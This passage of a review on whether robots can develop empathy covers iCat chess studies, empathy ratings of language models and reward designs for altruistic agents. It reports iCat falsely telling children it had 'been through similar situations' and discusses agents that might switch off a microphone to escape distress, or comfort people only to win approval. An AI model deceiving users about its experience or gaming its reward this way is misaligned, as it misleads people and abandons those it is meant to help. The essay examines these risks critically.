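| Virtual listener | Nothing | Copying faces or matching emotions | Virtual character; 84 raters | Nodding only | Questionnaire | Recognising, in one version |

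The best-supported achievement is that a robot can learn which faces and voices go with which feelings without labels from a designer, if people respond to it consistently. Three systems went on to share feelings, but none could attribute a shared feeling to the other person. No robot that learned from a caregiver came to act for anyone's good. The food-sharing agents did, after their designers made a partner's need count as the agent's own. iCat also comes closer to this than the robots raised by caregivers, because it tries to help when it estimates that a child is unhappy, but its designers wrote that rule.

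Most of the controls compare a model with a version that lacks some part. No study put a hand-designed robot and a developed one into the same unfamiliar situation, a comparison that would test Asada's case for development.

### Likeness to infants and recognition scores

The more freely designers can adjust a model, the less it means when their robot behaves like an infant. The relatedness infant has at least eight constants that its designers chose, and it still did not look away from the blank face, so its partial match with infant behavior is not impressive. Mareschal and Thomas (2007), in *Computational Modeling in Developmental Psychology*, therefore want models to be transparent, grounded and plausible as well as to reproduce observed data.

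Shic and Scassellati (2006), in *How Not to Evaluate a Developmental System*, warned against the opposite mistake of judging a model of development purely as engineering. Nico, a humanoid robot from Scassellati's laboratory, learned to work out which of six stuffed animals a person was looking at (Scassellati, Crick and colleagues, 2006, in *Social Development*). It needed 100 examples, about a hundredth of what comparable systems had needed. Infants do not master this skill until about 18 months of age. Learning quickly is an advantage in a product, but a model of infant development has to explain why infants take so long to learn the skill.

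A better approach is to test robots the way psychologists test infants. In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) point out that roboticists usually report a coarse score such as average reward, while developmental psychologists run tightly controlled experiments. They studied two-legged walking, but a similar experiment could test empathy. An experimenter could let a robot hear the same sob from a hurt boy, a boy who is pretending and a loudspeaker, and see which differences change its behaviour.

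Recognition accuracy is easier to interpret because one can compare it with guessing, but it depends heavily on who takes part. Nico was right 90 per cent of the time with the person it had learned from and 74 per cent of the time with five others. Guessing would have given about 17 per cent, so Nico had learned something general, but the first figure overstates how well it did with other people. The Cergy head's score apparently also comes from familiar partners.

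A system can also score well by exploiting accidental associations in the test material, and according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, AI systems have often done so. For example, a robot that had learned only that sad voices are quiet would pass a test in which every happy voice was loud, but it would also try to comfort a contented person who was humming quietly. Even a perfect score would show only that the robot could recognize emotions.

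### Playing chess with iCat

Researchers usually use questionnaires to judge empathy in robots that people interact with. In a study by Leite and colleagues, 16 Portuguese schoolchildren aged eight or nine played against iCat once a week for five weeks. The robot used the child's face and the state of the game to estimate whether the child felt positive or negative, and made a fitting expression. If the estimate was negative, it might also suggest a move, praise the child, play badly on purpose, or say it understood the feeling because it had "been through similar situations".

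Leite and colleagues predicted that the children would not tire of the robot, and ratings of engagement, helpfulness and social presence (the sense of being with someone) were about the same in the fifth week as in the first. In an earlier study, iCat had reacted only to how well it was doing in the game, and some social presence ratings had fallen over five sessions.

At the end, the children rated statements about support from 0 to 3. "iCat cares about me" averaged 2.75, and all 16 children gave the top mark to "I can count on iCat". When 416 American children rated the same statements about friends and classmates, the averages were 2.27 and 2.51. Leite and colleagues conclude that the children felt about as supported by the robot as children generally do by their peers.

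The comparison is shaky. The American children were 13 on average, and they were judging people, who could let them down in many more ways than a chess partner can. Leite and colleagues warn that children like to please adults, especially at school. The children's answers to the different statements about iCat were also much less consistent with one another than in the original questionnaire (0.52 against 0.91), perhaps partly because so many of them gave the top mark.

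The study also doesn't show that empathy kept the ratings up. It had no control group, and besides responding to feelings, the new iCat greeted children by name and remembered who had won last time. With only 16 children, a modest change in the ratings could have gone undetected.

*The influence of empathy in human-robot relations* (Leite, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) reports a different experiment, in which the group had used a control. iCat commented on a chess game between two people, empathising with one and staying neutral towards the other. The players it empathised with found it friendlier. This is better evidence that the robot's behaviour made the difference, but people may like anyone who takes their side.

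The interviews in the school also showed that when iCat played badly to help a struggling child, the children thought it had made a mistake. One could not understand why the robot had given up its queen. The children liked praise best and practical help least. Help that a child does not notice cannot raise the robot's rating, even if the child needs it.

### A high rating with nothing behind it

iCat at least estimated how the child felt. One version of the virtual listener managed without any such estimate. In its most basic form, the listener nodded when the speaker paused. A mimicry version also copied the movements of the speaker's facial muscles one by one, without assigning them to any emotion. An affect-matching version worked out which emotion the speaker was showing and expressed that emotion with its own face.

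Thirty-six people watched recordings in which each version listened to an actor's happy, sad or angry story. They rated the listener on an empathy questionnaire with scores from −32 to 32. Nodding alone averaged −5.47, mimicry 5.16 and affect matching 8.22. Mimicry and affect matching both scored significantly higher than nodding, but the difference between them was not significant.

In two further studies with 24 people each, the listener replied once the story was over. The mimicry version had no record of the speaker's emotion, so it could offer only a neutral reply such as "I understand". The affect-matching version could say that it was sorry. With simple stories, this still made no significant difference (7.62 for mimicry, 9.5 for affect matching). With harder stories, in which the emotion changed, mimicry scored 0.75 and affect matching 7.21. One of these stories, about a new dog,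 went from excitement through disgust and worry to happiness. Yalçın and DiPaola suggest that the mimicry version kept an expression that no longer fitted the story as a whole. Some raters called this version confused or indifferent.

Suppose the mimicry version is on a screen beside the playground. The boy with the scraped knee frowns, the character frowns too, and a passer-by finds it sympathetic. If the boy covers his face, the character's expression goes blank, although he is still just as upset. If he forces a grin because his friends are watching, the character grins. The boy's welfare affects the character only through his facial expression, and the character has no internal state that represents how he is doing.

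Ratings can still reveal crude failures, as they did with the harder stories. Leite and colleagues describe an experiment by Cramer and others in which people watched a four-minute film of iCat with an actor and trusted the robot less when its empathic reactions did not fit the situation. But a robot whose reactions look appropriate will get good ratings, whatever produces those reactions.

### Language models and the ratings

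Language models now get higher empathy ratings than people do. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports average ratings of 3.71 for human replies and 4.14 to 4.20 for replies from three language models, which newer models have since overtaken. It also cites Ong and colleagues, who pooled 19 comparisons and estimated a difference of 0.54 standard deviations in favour of AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 per cent of the time.

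Trained professionals are not necessarily judged more empathetic than AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people rated AI replies as more compassionate than even those of crisis responders. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy. In one, clinicians judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of physicians' answers. Another found no significant difference.

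Readers' beliefs about the author also affect the ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice that was written by a language model or a person and labelled as written by an AI or a human. The model's advice scored higher for cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50) and for motivational empathy, roughly the wish to help (4.28 against 3.93). The AI label lowered the rating for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, also varied the real and stated authors independently, using replies to patients. This design separates the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

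People's choices do not simply follow their ratings, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. People who feel empathy may also express it badly. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to support a language model that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and did better after personal coaching from a language model.

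A low rating therefore does not show that empathy is missing, and the mimicking listener shows that a high one does not establish that it is there. The ratings measure how well a reply expresses empathy to someone with particular beliefs about where it came from. If an engineer let a language model write MEI's sentences, MEI's ratings would probably rise, although nothing would have changed in the part that links voices to its bodily condition. (The ratings don't settle whether language models have an internal state that tracks the reader's welfare, because the raters judged only the text.)

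Perceived empathy is worth measuring if the aim is to comfort people, but it cannot show that a robot has developed empathy. Even for comfort, ratings of single replies can miss repetition. The models' replies tend to follow a template, which a reader may notice only after many conversations. iCat had only two jokes, and after five weeks seven of the 16 children named one of the jokes as the weirdest thing it had said or done.

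### The authenticity dispute

Angelica Lim thinks that authentic empathy depends partly on how the robot acquired it. Lim and Yalçin connect this with a question someone might ask a robot: how could it understand a feeling it has never had? A robot that has run out of power in a corridor, and whose caregiver comforted it afterwards, would have some experience to draw on.

Part of this is a claim about how people see robots, which could be tested by introducing two groups to the same robot. One group would hear that caregivers had raised it for a year, and the other that engineers had programmed it in a week. The effect of the AI label suggests that the story would affect how people see the robot. But a false story might have the same effect, in which case researchers would learn more about the listeners than about the robot.

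The argument is also in tension with the fact that robots can build on one another's learning. A robot that had just received another's memories would behave as though it had grown up with a caregiver, but it would be a copy, like the theme-park castle. If its empathy is as authentic as the original robot's, a robot's own history cannot be what makes its empathy authentic.

Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children respond to Kismet and other sociable robots, objects to robots displaying feeling at all. She argues that a robot that looks sorry encourages people to feel understood when nobody has understood them, and that people who get used to this may come to expect less from one another. iCat's remark that it had been through similar situations is easy to criticize because it was untrue. Leite and colleagues themselves ask whether children should know in advance that the robot's "concern"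 is not real.

Having a caregiver raise a robot would not answer Turkle's objection unless the robot also came to feel something. Honesty would answer part of the objection, since a robot could tell the boy that it probably feels nothing and then fetch someone who does. If people respond to robots as they do to chatbots, this admission would make the robot seem somewhat less emotionally empathic, but the boy would still get help.

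The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that a robot's empathy can be real without the right inner states. They see emotions largely as a way for partners to coordinate, with each adjusting to the other's expressions and intentions, and they locate empathy in this interaction. On their account, when Kismet and a woman took turns lowering their heads, the exchange was affective even though Kismet was reacting only to her tone of voice. People who watch recordings are therefore poor judges of a robot's empathy, because they are not part of the interaction.

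But partners can coordinate smoothly while one of them comes to harm. A salesman may match a customer's mood while selling her a loan she cannot repay. A robot might even share her worry and still sell her the loan. A more useful test of whether a robot would look after someone is to see what it does when looking after them is difficult or brings it no benefit.

### Tests that would count

One such test presents the robot with a new situation. If it has learned about distress from children who fall and cry, the experimenter could show it a boy who has lost his bag and gone quiet. A hand-designed robot should take the same test for comparison. The experimenter should also vary the boy's face and his situation separately, to show whether the robot is only mimicking his expression. The robot should have to pass these tests repeatedly, because it might succeed once by luck.

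The partners should also be unfamiliar. Researchers could report separate scores for the people a robot learned from and for strangers, as Scassellati and colleagues did with Nico. The strangers could include people who show distress in unusual ways. A robot that comforts only its caregiver may be attached to that person without having any wider concern for people.

Help should also cost the robot something. iCat gave up its queen for a child, but losing the game did it no harm. Suppose a robot helps whenever

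w·b > c

where b is how much the other person benefits, c is what helping costs the robot, and w is the weight it gives to the benefit. An experimenter can raise the cost until the robot stops. If b is 10 and the robot helps at a cost of 2 but not 3, then w is between 0.2 and 0.3. The robot also needs an easy escape from its own discomfort, such as switching off its microphone.

The caregiver's approval is the hardest influence to rule out. If a caregiver has smiled whenever the robot comforted someone, the robot may have learned to comfort people only to get smiles. The experimenter can test this by having the caregiver stop smiling, but the test has to run long enough for the robot's behavior to change. Suppose the robot initially values comforting someone at 1, this value falls by a tenth of its current level after each act without approval, and the robot stops when the value drops below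 the effort of acting, set at 0.2. It will comfort people 16 more times before it stops, so a robot that cared only about approval would pass a test of ten trials.

The boy's smile may also count as approval, so he should recover out of the robot's sight. The experimenter can also reverse the test by having the caregiver praise the robot for bringing plasters to a boy who isn't hurt and keeps pushing them away. If the robot is working for praise, it will go on bringing them.

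## Growth in stages compared with a fixed empathy reward, 1993 to 2026

Suppose two robots pass all these tests. A caregiver raised one, and a designer gave the other a fixed empathy reward. To find out what the upbringing added, it helps to compare separately how each robot estimates another's state, what makes that state matter to it, and the order in which it learned things.

### Detecting distress and caring about it

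A fixed empathy reward can be as simple as

R = r_self + w × (estimated welfare of the other)

where r_self is the reward for the robot's own affairs, such as keeping its battery charged, and w is the weight it gives to the other's welfare. Say that helping the boy with the scraped knee costs the robot 1 and relieves 3 units of distress, and that w is 0.5. If the boy is certainly upset, the robot gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 by helping. If he is upset with probability p, the expected gain is

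0.5 × 3 × p − 1

which is positive only when p is above two thirds.

A robot that learned about distress from loud children may put p, the probability that a child is upset, at 0.5 when a boy cries quietly, and it will leave him alone. Experience with quieter children could raise p to 0.9, and then the robot would help. But this experience does not set w, the weight the robot gives to relieving the boy's distress. If w were 0.3, relieving him would be worth at most 0.9 to the robot, so it would not help even if it were certain that he was upset.

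The order in which a robot learns could affect p or w. The modest claim for developmental staging is that it makes the robot's estimates more accurate, which would be useful whatever the reward. A much stronger claim is that developing in stages can lead a robot whose reward contains only r_self to value others. The stronger claim would have to be true for a robot to develop concern for others without a designer writing it in.

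### Agents with an empathy reward

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), a simulated robot judges another's situation by imagining itself in it. The program swaps the two agents' positions, and the robot's own value estimates, which it has learned by reinforcement, indicate how good the swapped situation would be. The robot then prefers actions with a high value of

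β × (own value) + (1 − β) × (value after swapping)

where β is its selfishness. For choosing between actions, this is the same as setting w to (1 − β)/β. A selfishness of 0.5 gives a w of 1, and a selfishness of 0.25 gives a w of 3.

In one test, the robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. Either could harm the other in a collision, and a harmed cat left the room. The cat was the only danger there, so a selfish robot had a reason to harm it. Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats but took longer to learn to survive.

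In the other test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4 and leave the human nothing, whereas a five-four split would give them 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot weighted the human's welfare three times as heavily as its own and, as expected, took fewer batteries than the human.

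The robot learned for itself what was dangerous and what was useful, but Bussmann and colleagues wrote the swapping procedure and chose β. The procedure worked even when the robot could not see the cat. The researchers also point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not, so projection works best for things that are bad for almost everyone, such as injury.

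Yoshida and Man tested agents' estimates of a partner's need separately from the weight they gave it. Some agents could see their partner's energy level and others could not. For some, the partner's need counted half as much as their own (w = 0.5), and for the rest it did not count at all. Agents shared food only when their partner's need counted.

| | Partner's need does not count | Partner's need counts |
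|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the need | Rarely shares | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| Can see the need | Rarely shares | Shares more when the partner is hungry |

What an agent gains and loses by passing food explains this pattern. In the simplest version, being hungry is 2.94 units worse for an agent than being well fed. A well-fed agent that passes food instead of eating it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, an average loss of 0.29. Feeding a hungry partner is worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 to the agent if the partner's need counts, and nothing if it doesn't.

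Another version gave the agents a possible selfish reason to help. Both could move around, but occasionally an accident left one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents whose reward did not depend on their partner's need still did not learn to help. This is evidence against the idea that vulnerable agents will look after each other because they may need each other later. The evidence is limited because each agent had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step, and the agents discounted future rewards so steeply that one 300 steps away counted for about 5 per cent of its value.

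Yoshida and Man also had agents learn to read their partners. A fixed network turned each agent's energy level into five numbers that stood in for a facial expression. The agent learned to recover its own energy level from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. In a version where the agent had to carry food to its partner, agents that could see the partner's expression and shared its need kept both alive for 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Without training in reading expressions, the figure was under 1,200. When the partner's need did not count, pairs lasted fewer than 370 steps, with or without training. Learning therefore more than doubled survival, but only in agents that already had a reason to help. (The agents were also lucky in their partners, since the same network produced everyone's expressions.)

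### Learning from one's own pain

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the developmental approach. Its agent explores a grid that contains dangers. When the agent gets into trouble, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red. A timed version of Hebbian learning links the colour to the emotion, so these neurons later fire when the agent sees another agent turn red.

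These neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons. When the other agent recovers and turns green again, dopamine rises, and the rise serves as a reward:

R = R_task + 30 × (S − P)

Here R_task is the reward for the agent's own task, S is how strongly the dopamine neurons fire, and P is how strongly the agent expected them to fire. The agent gains 10 for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step, so a detour to help the other agent substantially reduces R_task.

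Zhao and colleagues varied the agent's empathy by inhibiting its emotion neurons. When the neurons fired at 95 per cent of the maximum, the agent helped in every episode. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45 per cent in three to six, and at 10 per cent in none. Moderately empathic agents helped mainly when the detour was short. By the researchers' measure, an agent began to help when the empathy reward reached about 90 per cent of the reward for its own task.

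The researchers call this motivation intrinsic. The agent does learn from its own experience what red means, so designers do not need to label other agents' distress. But the researchers decided that distress would lower dopamine, chose the multiplier of 30, and made the empathy reward large enough to take priority because they held that an agent should never remain indifferent to others in distress. They also made helping the only way for the agent to end the distress it had picked up from another agent.

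A test with a dishonest partner shows how much can depend on the agent's estimate. When the partner was safe, it pretended to be in distress half the time. Over ten trials, the agent gave useful help 124 times, was fooled 63 times, and reached its own goal in only four trials. The distress was genuine in 66 per cent of the cases where it helped. Using the figures from the playground example, that is just below the two thirds needed for helping to be worthwhile, so a robot acting on those odds would stop helping altogether. Zhao and colleagues instead changed the agent's estimate, leaving its reward the same, by having it check whether its partner's surroundings resembled those in which it had suffered itself. It was then never fooled and reached its goal in all ten trials.

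In a game where three agents could clear ten snowdrifts, each cleared drift gave every agent a reward of 6 but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. Zhao's agents cleared about 8.5 drifts, compared with 4.59 for Bussmann's method and 4.28 for ordinary Q-learning. This comparison does not isolate the effect of empathy, because Zhao's agents cleared only 0.3 drifts when their empathy was set to zero. The Q-learning agents also had no empathy but cleared far more, so the two kinds of learner must differ in other ways.

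| Agents | Learned | Fixed by the designers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | What is good or bad for the agent itself | Swapping places, selfishness | All at once |
| Yoshida and Man | How expressions reflect energy, when to share | Energy needs, expressions, w = 0.5 | All at once |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which colour goes with distress, when to help | Link from distress to dopamine, size of the reward | Reading distress first, then helping |

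The weight does not have to be constant. Drugs and hormones can alter empathy in people, and Asada mentions oxytocin and vasopressin as natural examples. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an agent's empathic response to others depends on the relationships it has learned, so it can give gifts without being exploited. The agent's history can then affect how strongly it responds to another agent, but a designer still has to supply the rule that connects them.

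### Byrnes's innate social rewards

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks people are born with something like w. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, and regions with inborn drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. These drives supply rewards, for example by making pain bad and eating when hungry good.

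It is harder to see how an inborn drive could reward compassion, because genes can specify a circuit that reacts to a simple sight or sound but not which pattern in the cortex will come to mean "my friend is upset". Byrnes proposes that crude inborn detectors respond to faces and voices, and that learning extends this response to thinking about a person. In this account, attention then shifts briefly away from one's own bodily sensations, and the brainstem can treat whatever feeling the cortex still represents as the other person's. Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors but describes the specific social circuits as speculative.

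In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls one of the resulting rewards Sympathy Reward. It makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, and the effect reverses for enemies. In the formula, w is therefore positive for friends and negative for enemies, and it is larger for people who seem important. Asada's plan for stages did not explain why a robot that had regulated its distress would feel concern and not schadenfreude. Byrnes explains this by assuming an inborn circuit that treats friends and enemies differently.

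Byrnes also argues that people soon unlearn a desire if it stops predicting reward. This is a problem for the hope that concern can grow out of other drives, because a robot that had learned to help because its caregiver smiled would lose interest once the smiles stopped. The argument applies to robots that keep learning throughout their lives, as Byrnes believes brains do. A robot that stopped learning after training would continue to like helping, but would also keep any mistakes it had learned.

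An inborn reward does not guarantee help either. With a w of 0.5, the boy's 3 units of distress lower the robot's reward by 1.5. Helping removes that loss but takes away 1, so the robot ends up 0.5 better off. If it can switch off its microphone instead, and this takes away only 0.1, it ends up 1.4 better off and the boy is still crying. Byrnes thinks people do much the same when they look away from suffering, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or really doing fine. Byrnes therefore thinks we need to explain why people ever attend to a suffering friend. They may do so partly because they like others to think of them as compassionate, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, and partly because anxiety holds their attention.

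A designer could make looking away less attractive by basing the reward on what the robot believes instead of what it currently senses. Byrnes gives the example of people who see a spider. Closing their eyes doesn't solve the problem, because the thought that it is still in the room bothers them. A robot could likewise keep its estimate of the boy's welfare low until it had evidence that he had recovered, so switching off the microphone would not increase its reward.

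### Starting small

In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, like "the boy who the dogs chase runs", where the form of the last verb depends on a noun several words earlier. The network failed when Elman mixed simple and complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple ones and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture when he limited its memory at first and gradually extended it. Elman suggested that children's limited memory may help them learn language.

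Douglas Rohde and David Plaut got the opposite result in 1999. Their networks learned the complex sentences without starting small, and often performed worse when they started with simple ones, especially when word meanings restricted which words could go together. They suggested that Elman's networks had failed on the full mixture because their initial connections were too weak. Staged training can therefore appear to help because the network it is compared with was poorly tuned.

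Some of the most relevant evidence from robots concerns joint attention. In *Detecting Contingency between Self and Other Triggers Social Behavior*, Nagai, Asada and Hosoda (2004) had a robot learn to look where a person was looking. At first it looked at whatever stood out. When the person happened to be looking at the same object, the robot could link the direction of the person's gaze to its own movement. As this link became more reliable, the robot increasingly used the person's gaze to decide where to look.

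With this gradual shift, the robot learned joint attention without anyone telling it whether it was right. A robot that always followed its own interest did not find a consistent link. One that tried to follow the person's gaze from the start, before it had learned how, ended up repeating its past behaviour.

These comparisons support a gradual shift but do not isolate the effect of order. Where a robot looks determines what it sees, so the three robots also learned from different experiences. The robot that never shifted missed one stage entirely, rather than going through the same stages in a different order. Similarly, the robot that learned gestures with blurred vision did better than one with sharp vision throughout, but the sharp-sighted robot never saw the blurred images. Horii's touch model formed better emotion categories when its perception matured gradually, but the comparison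 was with perception that was mature from the start.

### Training machines on an infant's vision

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the order of stages more directly. They trained some image-recognition networks on object videos that started grey and blurred and became colourful and sharp in five stages. Other networks received the stages in reverse or mixed together at random. The team then measured how well the networks recognised objects in damaged images.

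When only colour changed, the error score (lower is better) was 84.8 for the natural order, 87.3 for the random mixture, 90.8 for networks that saw full colour throughout and 94.1 for the reverse order. However, the networks trained in the natural order had seen nearly normal images last, and a network may do best on what it saw most recently.

A second experiment dealt with this. The networks spent the first 30 per cent of their training on staged or shuffled images from a camera on an infant's head, and then all received the same ordinary training. All four types of network recognised objects in this footage better after staged images than after shuffled ones, by 3 to 16 percentage points. The data, network and length of training were the same, so this is good evidence that order can matter.

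The advantage did not extend to every task. One type of network recognised 41 per cent of silhouettes after staged training and 51 per cent after shuffled training. The team had also chosen the 30 per cent by searching for the best performance, which may have favoured the natural order.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated visual development from birth to age 25. They tested networks with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. People nearly always go by shape. When the networks chose either the shape or the texture, an ordinary network went by shape 34 per cent of the time, and a network with simulated development did so 83 per cent of the time.

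Much of that difference could come from the degraded images rather than their order, because the ordinary network received only the random blurring and greying applied to every network. A network that received the stages shuffled in time is a better test of order, and from a simulated age of 20 months it relied on shape less than the one trained in the natural order. Lu and colleagues also found that improving contrast sensitivity alone produced a shape preference of 73 per cent, while sharpening blurred vision alone produced only 41 per cent. Robot designers who want to imitate development therefore can't assume that blur is the most useful infant limitation to copy first.

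Order also seems to matter less in some other tasks. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to design neural networks and compared a planned sequence with a random one. The random order's best score matched or exceeded the planned order's at three of five steps and was clearly worse at one (0.258 against 0.322). The random order was also less stable, and at one point all 15 of the model's attempts failed. This was a single run, so the instability may have been bad luck.

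The vision and language experiments measured how well a system learned to recognise, predict or produce something. They provide evidence about p, the accuracy of an estimate, but not about whether staging can make an agent value anything new. Zhao's agents learned to read distress before they learned to help, but the researchers did not test another order. The reverse order might well do worse, because the agent would first practise ignoring signals it did not yet understand. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read expressions and to help at the same time, so separate stages are not always necessary.

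### The case for staging and the case for a fixed reward

A good argument for staging is that a robot's estimate of distress should rest on something it has experienced. If a designer equates welfare with smiling, a robot with a large w will try to produce smiles, perhaps by tickling a boy who wants to be left alone. A robot that has learned how its own injuries, expressions and recovery are related can draw on more evidence, and may notice that the boy is still limping. The vision experiments give some reason to hope that staged learning will also generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

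A second argument is that no single formula captures what is good for someone. In Byrnes's example, sympathy alone gives us some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink without asking, but the wish for approval usually stops us. A robot that grew up among many people might acquire many such restraints, which a designer would struggle to list in advance. None of the robots described so far has done this. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes also expresses strong concern that an approval reward would not work in a very advanced AI, but does not claim to have proved it.

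A fixed reward is simpler. Yoshida and Man got their agents to share food by adding one term to the reward. If a robot with such a reward ignores the boy, an engineer can check whether it failed to detect his distress or gave it too little weight, and can raise the weight w, for example from 0.3 to 0.5. If concern has grown through training, there may be no single number to adjust. The aim of a fixed reward is also explicit, so people can object to it before anyone builds the robot.

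But w is easier to inspect than the rest of the system. If a robot mistakes silence for contentment, we can predict little about its behavior from knowing that w is 0.5. Its estimate of what a person feels may also come from a large network that nobody fully understands. Making the robot's aim explicit also doesn't guarantee that the aim is good.

Like the robots with a fixed empathy reward, the robots that learned from caregivers had drives chosen by a designer. MEI started with flourishing and distress, the robot in Cergy treated a happy face as a reward, and Ogino rewarded a simulated parent for its infant's arousal. These drives were as fixed as Yoshida and Man's w, but they did not refer to another's welfare. A designer who leaves out w still has to choose some reward, and may choose a worse one.

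A designer can also combine growth in stages with an empathy reward, as Zhao and colleagues did. On present evidence, this seems the most promising option for someone who mainly wants a helpful robot. The designer builds in concern for others and uses development to improve the robot's understanding of what people feel. This approach would not show whether concern can develop without a designer building it in.

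### An experiment that would separate them

To test staging properly, researchers would train copies of the same agent with the same data and reward, and change only the order. The second experiment by Cai and colleagues comes close to this design, but it tests vision.

An empathy version could use recordings of the agent's own distress and recovery, of other people's expressions, and of situations in which someone needs help. One group of agents would receive the three kinds in that order, another in reverse, and a third mixed together. Recordings are necessary because an agent that acts freely creates its own experience, and one that already likes people would see more of them. Movellan and Watson used replays for a similar reason in their 1986 experiment with infants.

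Half the agents in each group would have a w of 0.5 and half a w of 0. All of them would also have ordinary social drives, such as a need for company or a liking for the caregiver's approval, since concern would otherwise have little to grow from. The possible results would mean different things:

| Effect of staging | Agents with w = 0 | Agents with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order makes no difference | Order makes no difference |
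| Better estimates only | No concern in any group | Staged agents help more accurately |
| New concern for others | Only staged agents show concern | Staged agents accept higher costs to help |

The researchers could check whether better estimates explained a difference by telling every agent exactly how the other person felt. An advantage that came only from better estimates would then disappear.

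The earlier disputes suggest some precautions. The researchers should tune the learning settings separately for each order, to avoid the problem Rohde and Plaut saw in Elman's comparison. All groups should finish with the same period of mixed training, as in the vision experiment, so that none has an advantage from what it saw last. The experiment would also need many runs. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times, and their best survival figures were still uncertain by 370 to 500 steps either way.

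The final test should include an easy way to look away, such as switching off the microphone. An agent that had practised helping before it discovered the switch might keep helping out of habit, even though switching off the microphone would bring it more reward. The agents would therefore need time to explore the switch, and the caregiver's approval would have to stop well before the end.

If staged agents with a w of 0 still gave something up to help a stranger, and the shuffled agents did not, staging would have produced a concern that nobody wrote into the reward. If both groups helped, the concern would have come from their social drives or experiences, not from the order of the stages.
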